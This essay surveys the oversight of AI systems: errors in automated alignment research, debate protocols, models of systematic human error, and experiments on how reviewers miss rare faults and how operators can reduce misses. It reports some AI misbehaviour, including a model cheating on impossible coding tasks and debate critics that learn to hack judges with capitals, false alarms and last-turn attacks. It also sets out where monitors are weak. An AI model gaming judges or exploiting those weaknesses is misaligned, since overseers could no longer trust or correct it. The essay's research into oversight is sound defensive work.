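*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that errors that collect where people are weak could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous system in the sincere belief that it is safe. The paper assumes that the AI agents doing alignment research are not scheming, meaning that they are not pursuing a hidden objective. Its argument depends on tasks that have no clear test of success and on which human judgement is systematically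 flawed, such as deciding how much a laboratory honesty test reveals about a system's behaviour in the world. If people train agents on flawed judgements of such work, the agents' research will contain errors that the same people are likely to miss.

Human research contains errors of this kind too, but Bowkis and colleagues give four main reasons why they should be harder to catch in AI research. Training on human approval concentrates errors where reviewers are weakest, as in the example above. Agents also make mistakes that people rarely make and so may not look for, such as giving a test a file name that reveals its purpose to the model under test. Some solutions may depend on arguments that people can't follow. And agents that share weights (the numbers a model learns in training), data and training methods may all make the same mistake, whereas independent researchers might correct one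 another. The paper's introduction adds that the volume of AI research makes shared errors harder to trace and puts reviewers under pressure to hurry.

The first reason has the most direct evidence. Unfamiliar mistakes could be harder or easier to catch, since an odd mistake may stand out more than an ordinary one. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. They cite tests on impossible coding tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model from April 2026, tried to cheat 45 percent of the time.

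Even a reviewer who misses nothing in any single study can end up with a wrong conclusion. Suppose the chance that a new system is scheming starts at 50 percent, and ten studies all come out reassuring. Each result is twice as likely if the system is not scheming. If the studies are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1 percent. But suppose there is a 10 percent chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption and so reveal nothing. The chance of scheming is then

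0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5%

This is about fifty times higher, although no individual study contains a mistake that a reviewer could have caught. In most sciences, later experiments would eventually expose the false assumption, but here that might happen only after the developer had deployed the dangerous system.

### Replies to the argument

In *Alignment is not solved*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike is more optimistic. He expects automated research to come from many small improvements to existing models, so that developers can adapt their safeguards as these arrive, though he concedes that tasks requiring research taste may hold it back. Pfau, who co-wrote the paper with Bowkis, replied that reviewers can't single out these tasks for special checking. An agent that writes code for an experiment makes dozens of small judgements, such as what to plot and which patterns to report, and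 reviewers can't recheck them all.

Another reply is that people will trust AI research less. In the LessWrong discussion of *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, one commenter predicted that people would know some of the research was bad but not which parts, so they would discount all of it. Millions of AI-written papers might then be worth only thousands of human ones, and the main harm would be lost productivity rather than false confidence.

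That seems right for how sensible readers would treat a single paper. It is less convincing for a large body of work, because discounting each study does not remove an error they all share. If a reader lets each study raise the odds of safety by only a tenth, and treats the studies as independent, a hundred of them would still multiply the odds by nearly 14,000. To avoid this, the reader has to limit how far the whole body of research can change their mind, which requires estimating how likely a shared error is.

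A commenter who tests physical AI systems, such as robots, thought that part of the problem was easier than the paper implies. Engineers can list the situations that matter and measure how many their tests cover, which replaces one large judgement with many smaller checks. The commenter acknowledged that this does not help with correlated evidence, and that a full list would not show whether the tests measure the right thing.

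Some experimental evidence is also optimistic. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports that AI systems acting as researchers had success with ten known alignment failures. But public benchmarks or automated auditing tools could measure progress on all ten, and the paper warns that the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. It therefore leaves Bowkis and colleagues' main claim largely untested.

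Bowkis and colleagues suggest three ways to test whether errors collect where people are weak. Researchers could see how well non-experts review an agent's work on problems that only experts can judge. They could also ask agents to redo research that people finished after the agents' training data ends, so that the right answer is known. In a third test, one team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team would try to find them with AI help. The errors that the second team missed would show where reviewers are weak. Deliberately hidden errors may differ from those that training produces by accident.

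### Debate before a judge

Debate is a method of training AI systems that is meant to make their errors easier for people to notice. As *RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking* explains, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018. Two systems argue before a judge, and one gains whatever reward the other loses. A person who can't check a long proof might still check the one line that the opponent attacks. If true claims are easier to defend than false ones, the systems should learn to answer honestly. But they also learn to persuade the judge, a problem that debate is supposed to solve.

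In the Google DeepMind experiments, one model proposed a solution, another criticised it, and the judge decided whether it was correct. Training with a critic closed about 45 percent of the gap in peak accuracy between training on the judge's verdicts alone and training on the true answers. However, the critic learned tricks too, writing in capitals and claiming that the solution contained a catastrophic flaw. Brown-Cohen and Kenton had to limit the length of the critic's visible arguments because accuracy collapsed in early trials without a limit. The limit may have cut off some valid criticism.

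*RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking* describes similar behaviour in a smaller experiment with a weak judge. In longer debates, the critic learned to agree with a solution at first and then denounce it in its last turn, when the other side could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions (false alarms, in signal detection theory), although the solutions kept improving. These errors may be tolerable if developers use debate only for training, because they keep the improved solver and discard the critic. They would be a serious fault in a debate that decides which outputs to block.

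Other recent results are mixed. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* found that extra rounds of debate made the judge harder to exploit, but that optimising both sides worked no better than optimising the proposer against a fixed critic. Guan and Hou's *When Debate Fails* reports misaligned incentives in a related game, despite matching the rewards to the theory's assumptions. The judges in the Google DeepMind, spurious-critic and best-of-N experiments were language models, so the results do not show how often human judges would be fooled.

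### A judge who is wrong on some questions

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) asked how to protect a debate from a human judge who makes systematic errors. He wrote it while at the AI Security Institute. According to 80,000 Hours, he is now chief scientist of Resolution, a research organisation he cofounded.

Irving starts with a long procedure that would reach a safe answer if someone ran it in full. At many points in the procedure, a person has to answer a question. Irving models this person as an oracle, *H*, which takes a question *x* and returns an answer that may vary from one occasion to the next. Running the whole procedure would take far too long, so two AI debaters argue about the result and ask the person only a few of the questions.

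This could work if the person never made systematic errors. Irving instead assumes only that *H* is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ, which specifies how likely each question is to come up, and that nobody knows which questions *H* gets wrong.

One debater, Alice, tries to convince the judge that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute it. Irving's extra rule lets Bob choose a set of questions and replace the person's answers to them with anything he likes. The set may be no larger than the assumed share of errors. If R(*x*) = 1 marks the questions that Bob chooses, the condition is

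Pr(R(*x*) = 1) ≤ ε, for *x* drawn from μ

In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing strategy, Alice can win if and only if some argument for her statement survives any such set of replacements. This protects against the person's own errors because Bob could replace exactly the answers that the person gets wrong with correct ones, and a surviving argument must survive that too. The guarantee applies only when Alice wins. If she loses, her statement may still be true, so the rule avoids misses but causes more false alarms.

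Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1 percent, so Bob can overwrite 100 answers. If Alice's argument needs three particular answers to be right, Bob can overwrite one of them and win. If it needs only a majority of 250 answers, and all 250 support her, she still has 150 after Bob overwrites 100. Alice therefore needs arguments with a lot of independent support. Safety assessments may seldom provide such support, if Bowkis and colleagues are right that the evidence in them is highly correlated.

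The result also assumes debaters of unlimited ability. Real debaters can only account for sets of errors they can describe efficiently, and Irving is unsure how much of the guarantee would remain.

### Natural questions and questions from debates

The guarantee depends on which questions μ covers, because people may be right about nearly all the questions they normally see but still be wrong about the strange ones that trained debaters put to them.

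Suppose people are wrong on one natural question in 1,000, but 40 percent of the questions that arise in debates are ones they get wrong. If the rule sets Bob's allowance as a share of natural questions, he can overwrite the answers to all the questions people get wrong, and Alice can't rely on any of those answers. If the rule sets his allowance as a share of the questions that debates produce, but keeps ε at one in 1,000, he can overwrite far fewer answers than people get wrong, so the assumption behind the guarantee is false.

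Developers can run the trained debaters to see which questions debates produce, but they may not know the distribution of natural questions. In both cases, it is still an assumption that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions.

Bob's set is also too large to write down. Irving would instead save a copy of Bob, called Cliff, after Bob has seen the statement under debate but before the argument begins. Whenever the debate has a question for the person, someone asks Cliff whether to reject that question, then resets him so that he can't adapt his replies. Testing Cliff on questions drawn from μ shows whether he rejects too many. But Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance, and Irving did not know how to avoid this.

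### Whether anyone can check ε

In a comment on the post, the computer engineer Wei Dai objected that nobody can verify ε by experiment for many of the questions that matter, because there are no true answers to compare with people's. Irving replied that in some cases a team of experts with plenty of time can give more accurate answers, and we can learn something about ε by comparing these with ordinary answers, provided we know μ. Otherwise, he said, developers could choose a practical value by increasing ε until the system stopped making useful progress, then reducing it a little, though he admitted that this option "isn't amazing".

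The expert comparison would actually measure how often judges err, but it can't reveal errors that the experts share, and Recchia and colleagues warn that evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors. If the experts are reliable, the same calculation applies as for seeded tests, so judges who make no errors on 300 questions drawn from real debates are probably wrong on less than 1 percent of such questions. The developer would have to repeat the test after further training, since the debaters may have learned to ask different questions.

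Setting ε to the highest value at which the system is still useful does not show how often human judges are wrong, so it may give less protection than is needed. For example, if judges are wrong on 5 percent of questions but the system stops being useful when ε exceeds 2 percent, the developer will set ε too low and the guarantee will not hold.

Dai also doubted that many statements would have a robust enough argument. He compared the judge to an oracle that knows whether any computer program will eventually stop. The programs relevant to one dispute are a tiny fraction of all programs, so Bob could overwrite every useful answer and stay within his allowance. The earlier example has the same weakness. With a million possible questions instead of 10,000, Bob could overwrite 10,000 answers, including all 250 that support Alice. A narrower set of questions would reduce his allowance, but someone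 would have to justify which questions to include. Irving's reply did not address this point.

Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, wanted a much richer theory of human error. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or stressed, and manipulation can push their mistakes in a particular direction. Irving's protocol does not require knowing the cause of an error, but a single ε has to cover tired judges as well as rested ones.

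One proposal is to model the judge of a debate with signal detection theory. Judges would rate the truth of each smaller claim within the debate and state how confident they were. Researchers could then calculate each judge's d′, a measure of how well they tell true claims from manipulative ones, and see whether confidence rises with accuracy. This could separate judges who can't tell the difference from those who are too ready to believe. But the method would work only on debates where researchers already know which claims are true, and they would have to assume that judges do as well on other debates.

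## Reducing misses and what each measure costs

The remedy for a missed error depends on why the reviewer missed it. The reviewer may be unable to recognise the error, want more evidence before objecting, have stopped paying attention or have too much to check.

### Making reviewers readier to object

A reviewer's threshold for flagging an output is the easiest thing to change, because instructions or incentives may be enough to move it. But lowering it causes more false alarms. Suppose a reviewer with a d′ of 2 misses 30 percent of errors, and 100 of 10,000 outputs are faulty. If the reviewer lowers their threshold until they miss only 20 percent, they catch 10 more errors and raise about 530 more false alarms, or 53 for each extra error caught.

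Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota tested several ways of motivating people to find rare targets in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). Volunteers without medical training searched mammograms or, in one experiment, arrays of letters, and 4 percent of the images contained a target. Some volunteers received false feedback, such as being told that they missed about 40 percent of cancers while most people missed 20 percent. Each group had 20 people.

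| What the volunteers were told or did | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Told that they missed too many cancers | Fell | Rose |
| Told that they made too many errors of both kinds | No reliable change | Rose |
| Signed a pledge to do their best (letters) | Fell | No reliable change |
| Signed the same pledge (mammograms) | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| Read an emotive text on the task's medical importance | Fell | No reliable change |

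The false feedback about misses shifted the criterion but left d′ roughly unchanged. Operators using this method would have to deceive their reviewers, and the volunteers who received the feedback also rated their own effort lower than the others did. Reminding people why the task matters looks like a better option because it requires almost no resources. But it worked in one session with 20 people per group, and professional reviewers may have heard the message too often for it to have much effect. Operators could also use financial incentives. Kunar and colleagues cite experiments in which people missed fewer rare targets when researchers rewarded them for finding these and fined them for misses.

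### Seeded errors as a remedy

Seeding errors makes errors less rare, so it may reduce misses as well as measure them. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes an early version of this idea, in which volunteers searched 1,000 X-ray images of luggage, 2 percent of which contained a target. The researchers interrupted them with ten bursts of 40 images, half of them with a target, and gave feedback only during the bursts. People then missed no more targets when targets were rare than when they were common, but they raised more false alarms and their d′ stayed about the same. Two later studies, of baggage screeners and of people who read cervical cancer tests, found that bursts also raised d′. The effect fades within a few dozen images.

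In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) scattered the extra targets through the session instead. Students looked for two letters among similar shapes, and each letter appeared on 10 percent of trials. Adding 50 "probe" trials, which all contained a target, to 150 ordinary trials cut misses on the ordinary trials from 32 to 24 percent in one experiment and from 31 to 26 percent in another. False alarms did not rise detectably.

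Becker and colleagues think the probes led people to expect the probed letters more often and search for their features first, which changed where they looked. Eye tracking supports this. The share of targets that people never looked at fell from 17.8 to 12.5 percent, while the share they looked at but missed did not change reliably. The false-alarm rates are weaker evidence against a change of criterion, because a shift large enough to explain the first result would have raised a false-alarm rate of 1 percent only to about 1.8 percent.

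The probes only helped people find the targets they contained. When every probe contained the same letter, people became no better at finding the other one. An operator who seeds only wrong figures should therefore not expect reviewers to notice more missing caveats. The probes also increased the number of items by a third, so an operator who seeds one output in 100 would probably see a much smaller effect. Becker and colleagues do cite some supporting evidence from real work, where screeners detected more threats at airports that had adopted projected threat images than at those that had not.

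Chen and Howe asked whether extra targets are a better use of reviewers' time than a second reader. In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read each mammogram and a third settles disagreements. Chen and Howe simulated this arrangement with volunteers and compared it with having one person read each image. In the single-reader arrangement, they replaced the second readings with "catch trials" that always contained a target, which raised the share of images with a target from 4 to 44 percent.

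When the targets were letters, the evidence that catch trials gave a higher d′ was weak (odds of about 3 to 1). When the targets were shapes that resembled tumours, catch trials raised both hits and false alarms, and d′ was about the same in both arrangements. Chen and Howe concluded that they could not recommend a clinical trial. Only 14 people did the first reading in each experiment, so they could have missed a modest gain. But in the letter experiment, people with catch trials took an average of 23 seconds to declare an image clear, compared with 14 seconds in the other arrangement, so catch trials may have required more work for the same number of images.

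These findings are compatible because Becker and colleagues compared seeded errors against no remedy. An operator with one reviewer can expect some benefit from seeding errors, but an operator that already pays for two reviewers has no good reason to replace the second with seeded errors.

Other attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect have worked less well. According to Becker and colleagues, the effect persisted when an eye tracker showed people which areas they had not yet searched, when people saw half of the items at a time, and when they had to wait before answering. This suggests that review software may not reduce misses much by highlighting unread passages or disabling the approval button for a few seconds.

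### Rest, rotation and fewer requests

Rest restores attention, but the size of the effect in a given job is unknown. Schumann, Steinborn and colleagues report in *Restoration of Attention by Rest in a Multitasking World* (2022) that even breaks of under three minutes typically improve performance on continuous mental work. They give no average effect because the tasks, measures and kinds of break differ too much between studies. *An adjustable wave model for attention restoration* (2026) treats how best to structure breaks as an open question.

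Schumann and colleagues do not count waiting as rest if the person has to stay ready to respond. Someone who monitors an agent's actions therefore gets no break when the agent is inactive, and needs a colleague to take over in order to rest. Five minutes off in every half hour takes up a sixth of the reviewer's time. The half-hour rests that restored performance in Mackworth's clock experiments would take up half.

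*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that prolonged use of AI agents weakens the abilities people need to oversee them. It recommends enforced breaks, shifts for long-running tasks, and rotation between tasks or between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. With rotation, however, a reviewer who takes over halfway through a run doesn't know what the agent has already done.

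Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers may need a break when they miss seeded errors, review faster while their approval rate stays the same, or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. They acknowledge that tracking these signs is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge performance. They also cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. For example, a reviewer whose manager tracks review times can leave each file open for longer. Catching seeded errors is harder to fake, so missed ones are the best of these signals.

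An operator can also send people fewer requests. Mitchell and colleagues propose rules for what an agent may do without approval, automated checks of anything that needs no judgement, and batch review, in which the agent finishes a unit of work and presents all the changes together. The effect on escapes depends on what the rules let through. Suppose a developer gets 200 requests, 4 of them dangerous, and misses half of the dangerous ones. If a new rule automatically approves 160 requests, including one dangerous one, the developer's miss rate on the other three must fall below a third for safety to improve.

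Batch review lets people see related actions side by side, but only after the actions have happened, so it suits only actions that can be undone. Cutting reviewers' workload too far could also backfire. Hemmerich and colleagues cite evidence that people can be less vigilant when a task demands too little of them, as well as when it demands too much.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing makes people think about a case before they can accept the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) is the best-known evidence in its favour. In its online experiment, 199 people looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace so that the meal had fewer carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75 percent of the time. Some people saw the advice with an explanation, while others used forcing designs, such as one that made them wait for the advice.

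When the AI was wrong, people followed it in 64 percent of their choices with ordinary explanations and 48 percent with forcing. The share of correct choices rose from 8 to 27 percent. However, people without AI chose correctly 49 percent of the time on the same questions, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice.

Overall accuracy was almost the same with and without forcing (57 and 56 percent). This implies that when the AI was right, people chose correctly roughly 67 percent of the time with forcing and 72 percent without it. At those rates, forcing would lower overall accuracy for any system that is wrong in less than about a fifth of cases. It may still be worthwhile if misses do much more harm than false alarms. Users also found the forcing designs more complex.

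Answering before seeing the AI's answer did not help the physicians who classified heart sounds. Schlicker and colleagues found that in the last block, where the AI was always wrong, physicians who answered first were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the AI's answer first. With 24 people in each group, that gap could be chance. But the physicians who answered first then abandoned many correct answers, so requiring people to form a judgement first does not ensure that they keep it.

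An operator could record the reviewer's first answer and send every disagreement with the AI to a second person, instead of letting the first reviewer switch to the AI's answer. This would take more time, though Schlicker and colleagues suggest that judging cases independently may help physicians keep their diagnostic skills.

The type of question also matters. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI system's plans for writing tasks. Asking about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively and did not increase mental load. Asking what would happen if a key step changed worked less well, and asking both questions worked no better than asking only the first. Participants nevertheless thought the second question was more helpful, so an operator should choose between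 such prompts by counting misses rather than by asking users which they prefer.

### What more evidence achieves

Raising sensitivity is the only way to reduce misses without more false alarms or fewer items. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, provide a formula for what it takes:

*m* = Φ(a − b√I)

I is the total evidence about whether an output is faulty, which is the sum of what anyone could see, what the reviewer's skill adds and what an automated checker adds. The size of the error is b, and a depends on the false-alarm rate the operator accepts. The reviewer's d′ is b√I when they use all of this evidence.

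At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, a is 1.645. If b√I is 3, the miss rate is Φ(−1.355), or about 9 percent. If the automated checker supplied half the evidence and then fails, b√I falls to 3/√2, or 2.12, and the miss rate rises to about 32 percent.

Raising d′ from 2 to 3 would cut misses from 36 to 9 percent at the same false-alarm rate, but because d′ grows with the square root of the evidence, it takes 2.25 times as much evidence. The formula also assumes that the sources are independent, so a checker that repeats what the reviewer already knows adds less than you would expect from its own test score.

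It is therefore best to start by giving reviewers evidence they lack altogether, such as a list of what a cloud role permits when a command assigns that role. Targeted tests, such as running the billing program on a charge with an equal refund, also provide such evidence. Training can teach reviewers which tests to try and which faults to expect. But somebody has to know about a fault before they can write a test or a lesson for it, and both need updating as the system's errors change.

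An operator can also choose better reviewers. Peltier and Becker found that five quick measures, including visual memory and attentional control, together explained more than half of the variation in how well students found rare targets. High scorers did not make more false alarms. The strongest predictor, a short search task in which half of the displays contained a target, explained 45 percent of the variation by itself (a correlation of 0.67). A brief test with many seeded errors may therefore identify the better reviewers, even though it understates how often they will miss errors at work.

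### Keeping skills for when the checker fails

Gan and Gan's main concern is that reviewers lose skill when a good automated checker does most of the work. They simulated organisations that choose how much unaided practice to pay for, given the cost of practice and the full harm from missed errors. The checker is out of action a fifth of the time. These are the miss rates after a long spell in which it has worked:

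| Automated checker | While it works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 13.2% | 25.0% | 22.2% |
| Intermediate | 8.9% | 50.0% | 25.4% |
| Most informative | 0.7% | 78.5% | 28.5% |

Over the long run, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8 percent of errors, compared with 15 percent for the one with the weakest checker, and its total costs are lower, so it is not being careless when it skips routine practice. But without that practice, its people are the least able to cope when the checker fails. A guarantee against irreversible harm has to hold at that moment, which is also when an attacker would choose to act.

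These numbers come from assumed costs and rates of forgetting. The closest real evidence is a colonoscopy study that Gan and Gan cite. In procedures without AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of patients before their clinics introduced AI support and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The patients or the doctors' effort may have changed, so the fall does not prove that doctors lost skill.

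Some industries already require practice. American reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts a quarter to keep their active status, and airline pilots need three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. Gan and Gan suggest a similar minimum for reviewers, along with regular tests in which they work without the checker. Mitchell and colleagues also want people to perform the underlying task regularly without AI. Such practice slows work down. In the simulation, the organisation with the best checker had costs about 15 percent higher when it was required to be able to catch half of all errors at any time.

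Promising to retrain reviewers after a failure is no substitute. If skill fades by 10 percent per period and new training takes four periods to have an effect, reviewers must start with 37 percent more skill than the task needs. Accepting more false alarms during the outage works faster. Raising the false-alarm rate from 5 to 20 percent would cut the worst miss rate in the table from 78.5 to about 49 percent.

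### Limiting the harm from a miss

Operators can also strengthen a guarantee by making actions reversible, without catching more errors, but this protects only against harm that someone notices in time. If backups last 30 days and users notice 90 percent of wrongful deletions within that period, one in ten of the wrongful deletions that overseers miss still causes permanent loss. Keeping backups longer takes more storage and may conflict with duties to delete personal data.

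A delay before an action takes effect helps only if someone uses it to check the action. Holding outgoing payments for a day gives the accounts department time to query them, but if nobody examines them, the only effect is that they go out late. Gan and Gan add that an organisation whose checker has failed may be able to postpone decisions or suspend the service, and may then need little or no human reserve.

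Limits on an agent's actions can cap losses regardless of how many errors reviewers miss. An agent that can pay at most €500 per invoice and €2,000 a day cannot lose more than €2,000 a day, even if the reviewer approves every false invoice. The daily limit matters because errors can arrive as many small payments. The agent must not be able to change either limit. The drawback is that larger legitimate payments have to wait for separate approval.

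The remaining option is to claim less. An operator who has tested one kind of error under one workload can make a guarantee about that kind of error and that workload. Such a guarantee might read:

> From 1 September to 30 November 2026, we planted 300 commands that would have deleted customer data without instructions to do so. Of these, 294 reached a reviewer (coverage of 98 percent), and reviewers approved 9 of the 294 (a miss rate of 3.1 percent). If real commands of this kind are as easy to catch as the planted ones, we are 95 percent confident that fewer than 8 percent get past review. Reviewers also refused 4 percent of harmless commands. These figures apply to the current version of the agent in sessions of up to two hours, with at most 40 requests an hour and about one planted error per 100 requests. We make no claim about other errors or deliberately disguised commands. We can restore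 deleted data for 30 days. We will repeat the test after every update to the agent.

Producing this statement requires reviewing about 30,000 requests, which takes 750 hours at 40 requests an hour. The reviewers it describes are much better than those in most of the experiments. Yet if the agent attempted 20 such deletions a year and 5 percent got through, as in the test, the chance of at least one getting through in a year would be 64 percent. The operator could not promise that no such command will run, and any promise that customers will keep their data would have to depend on the backups.
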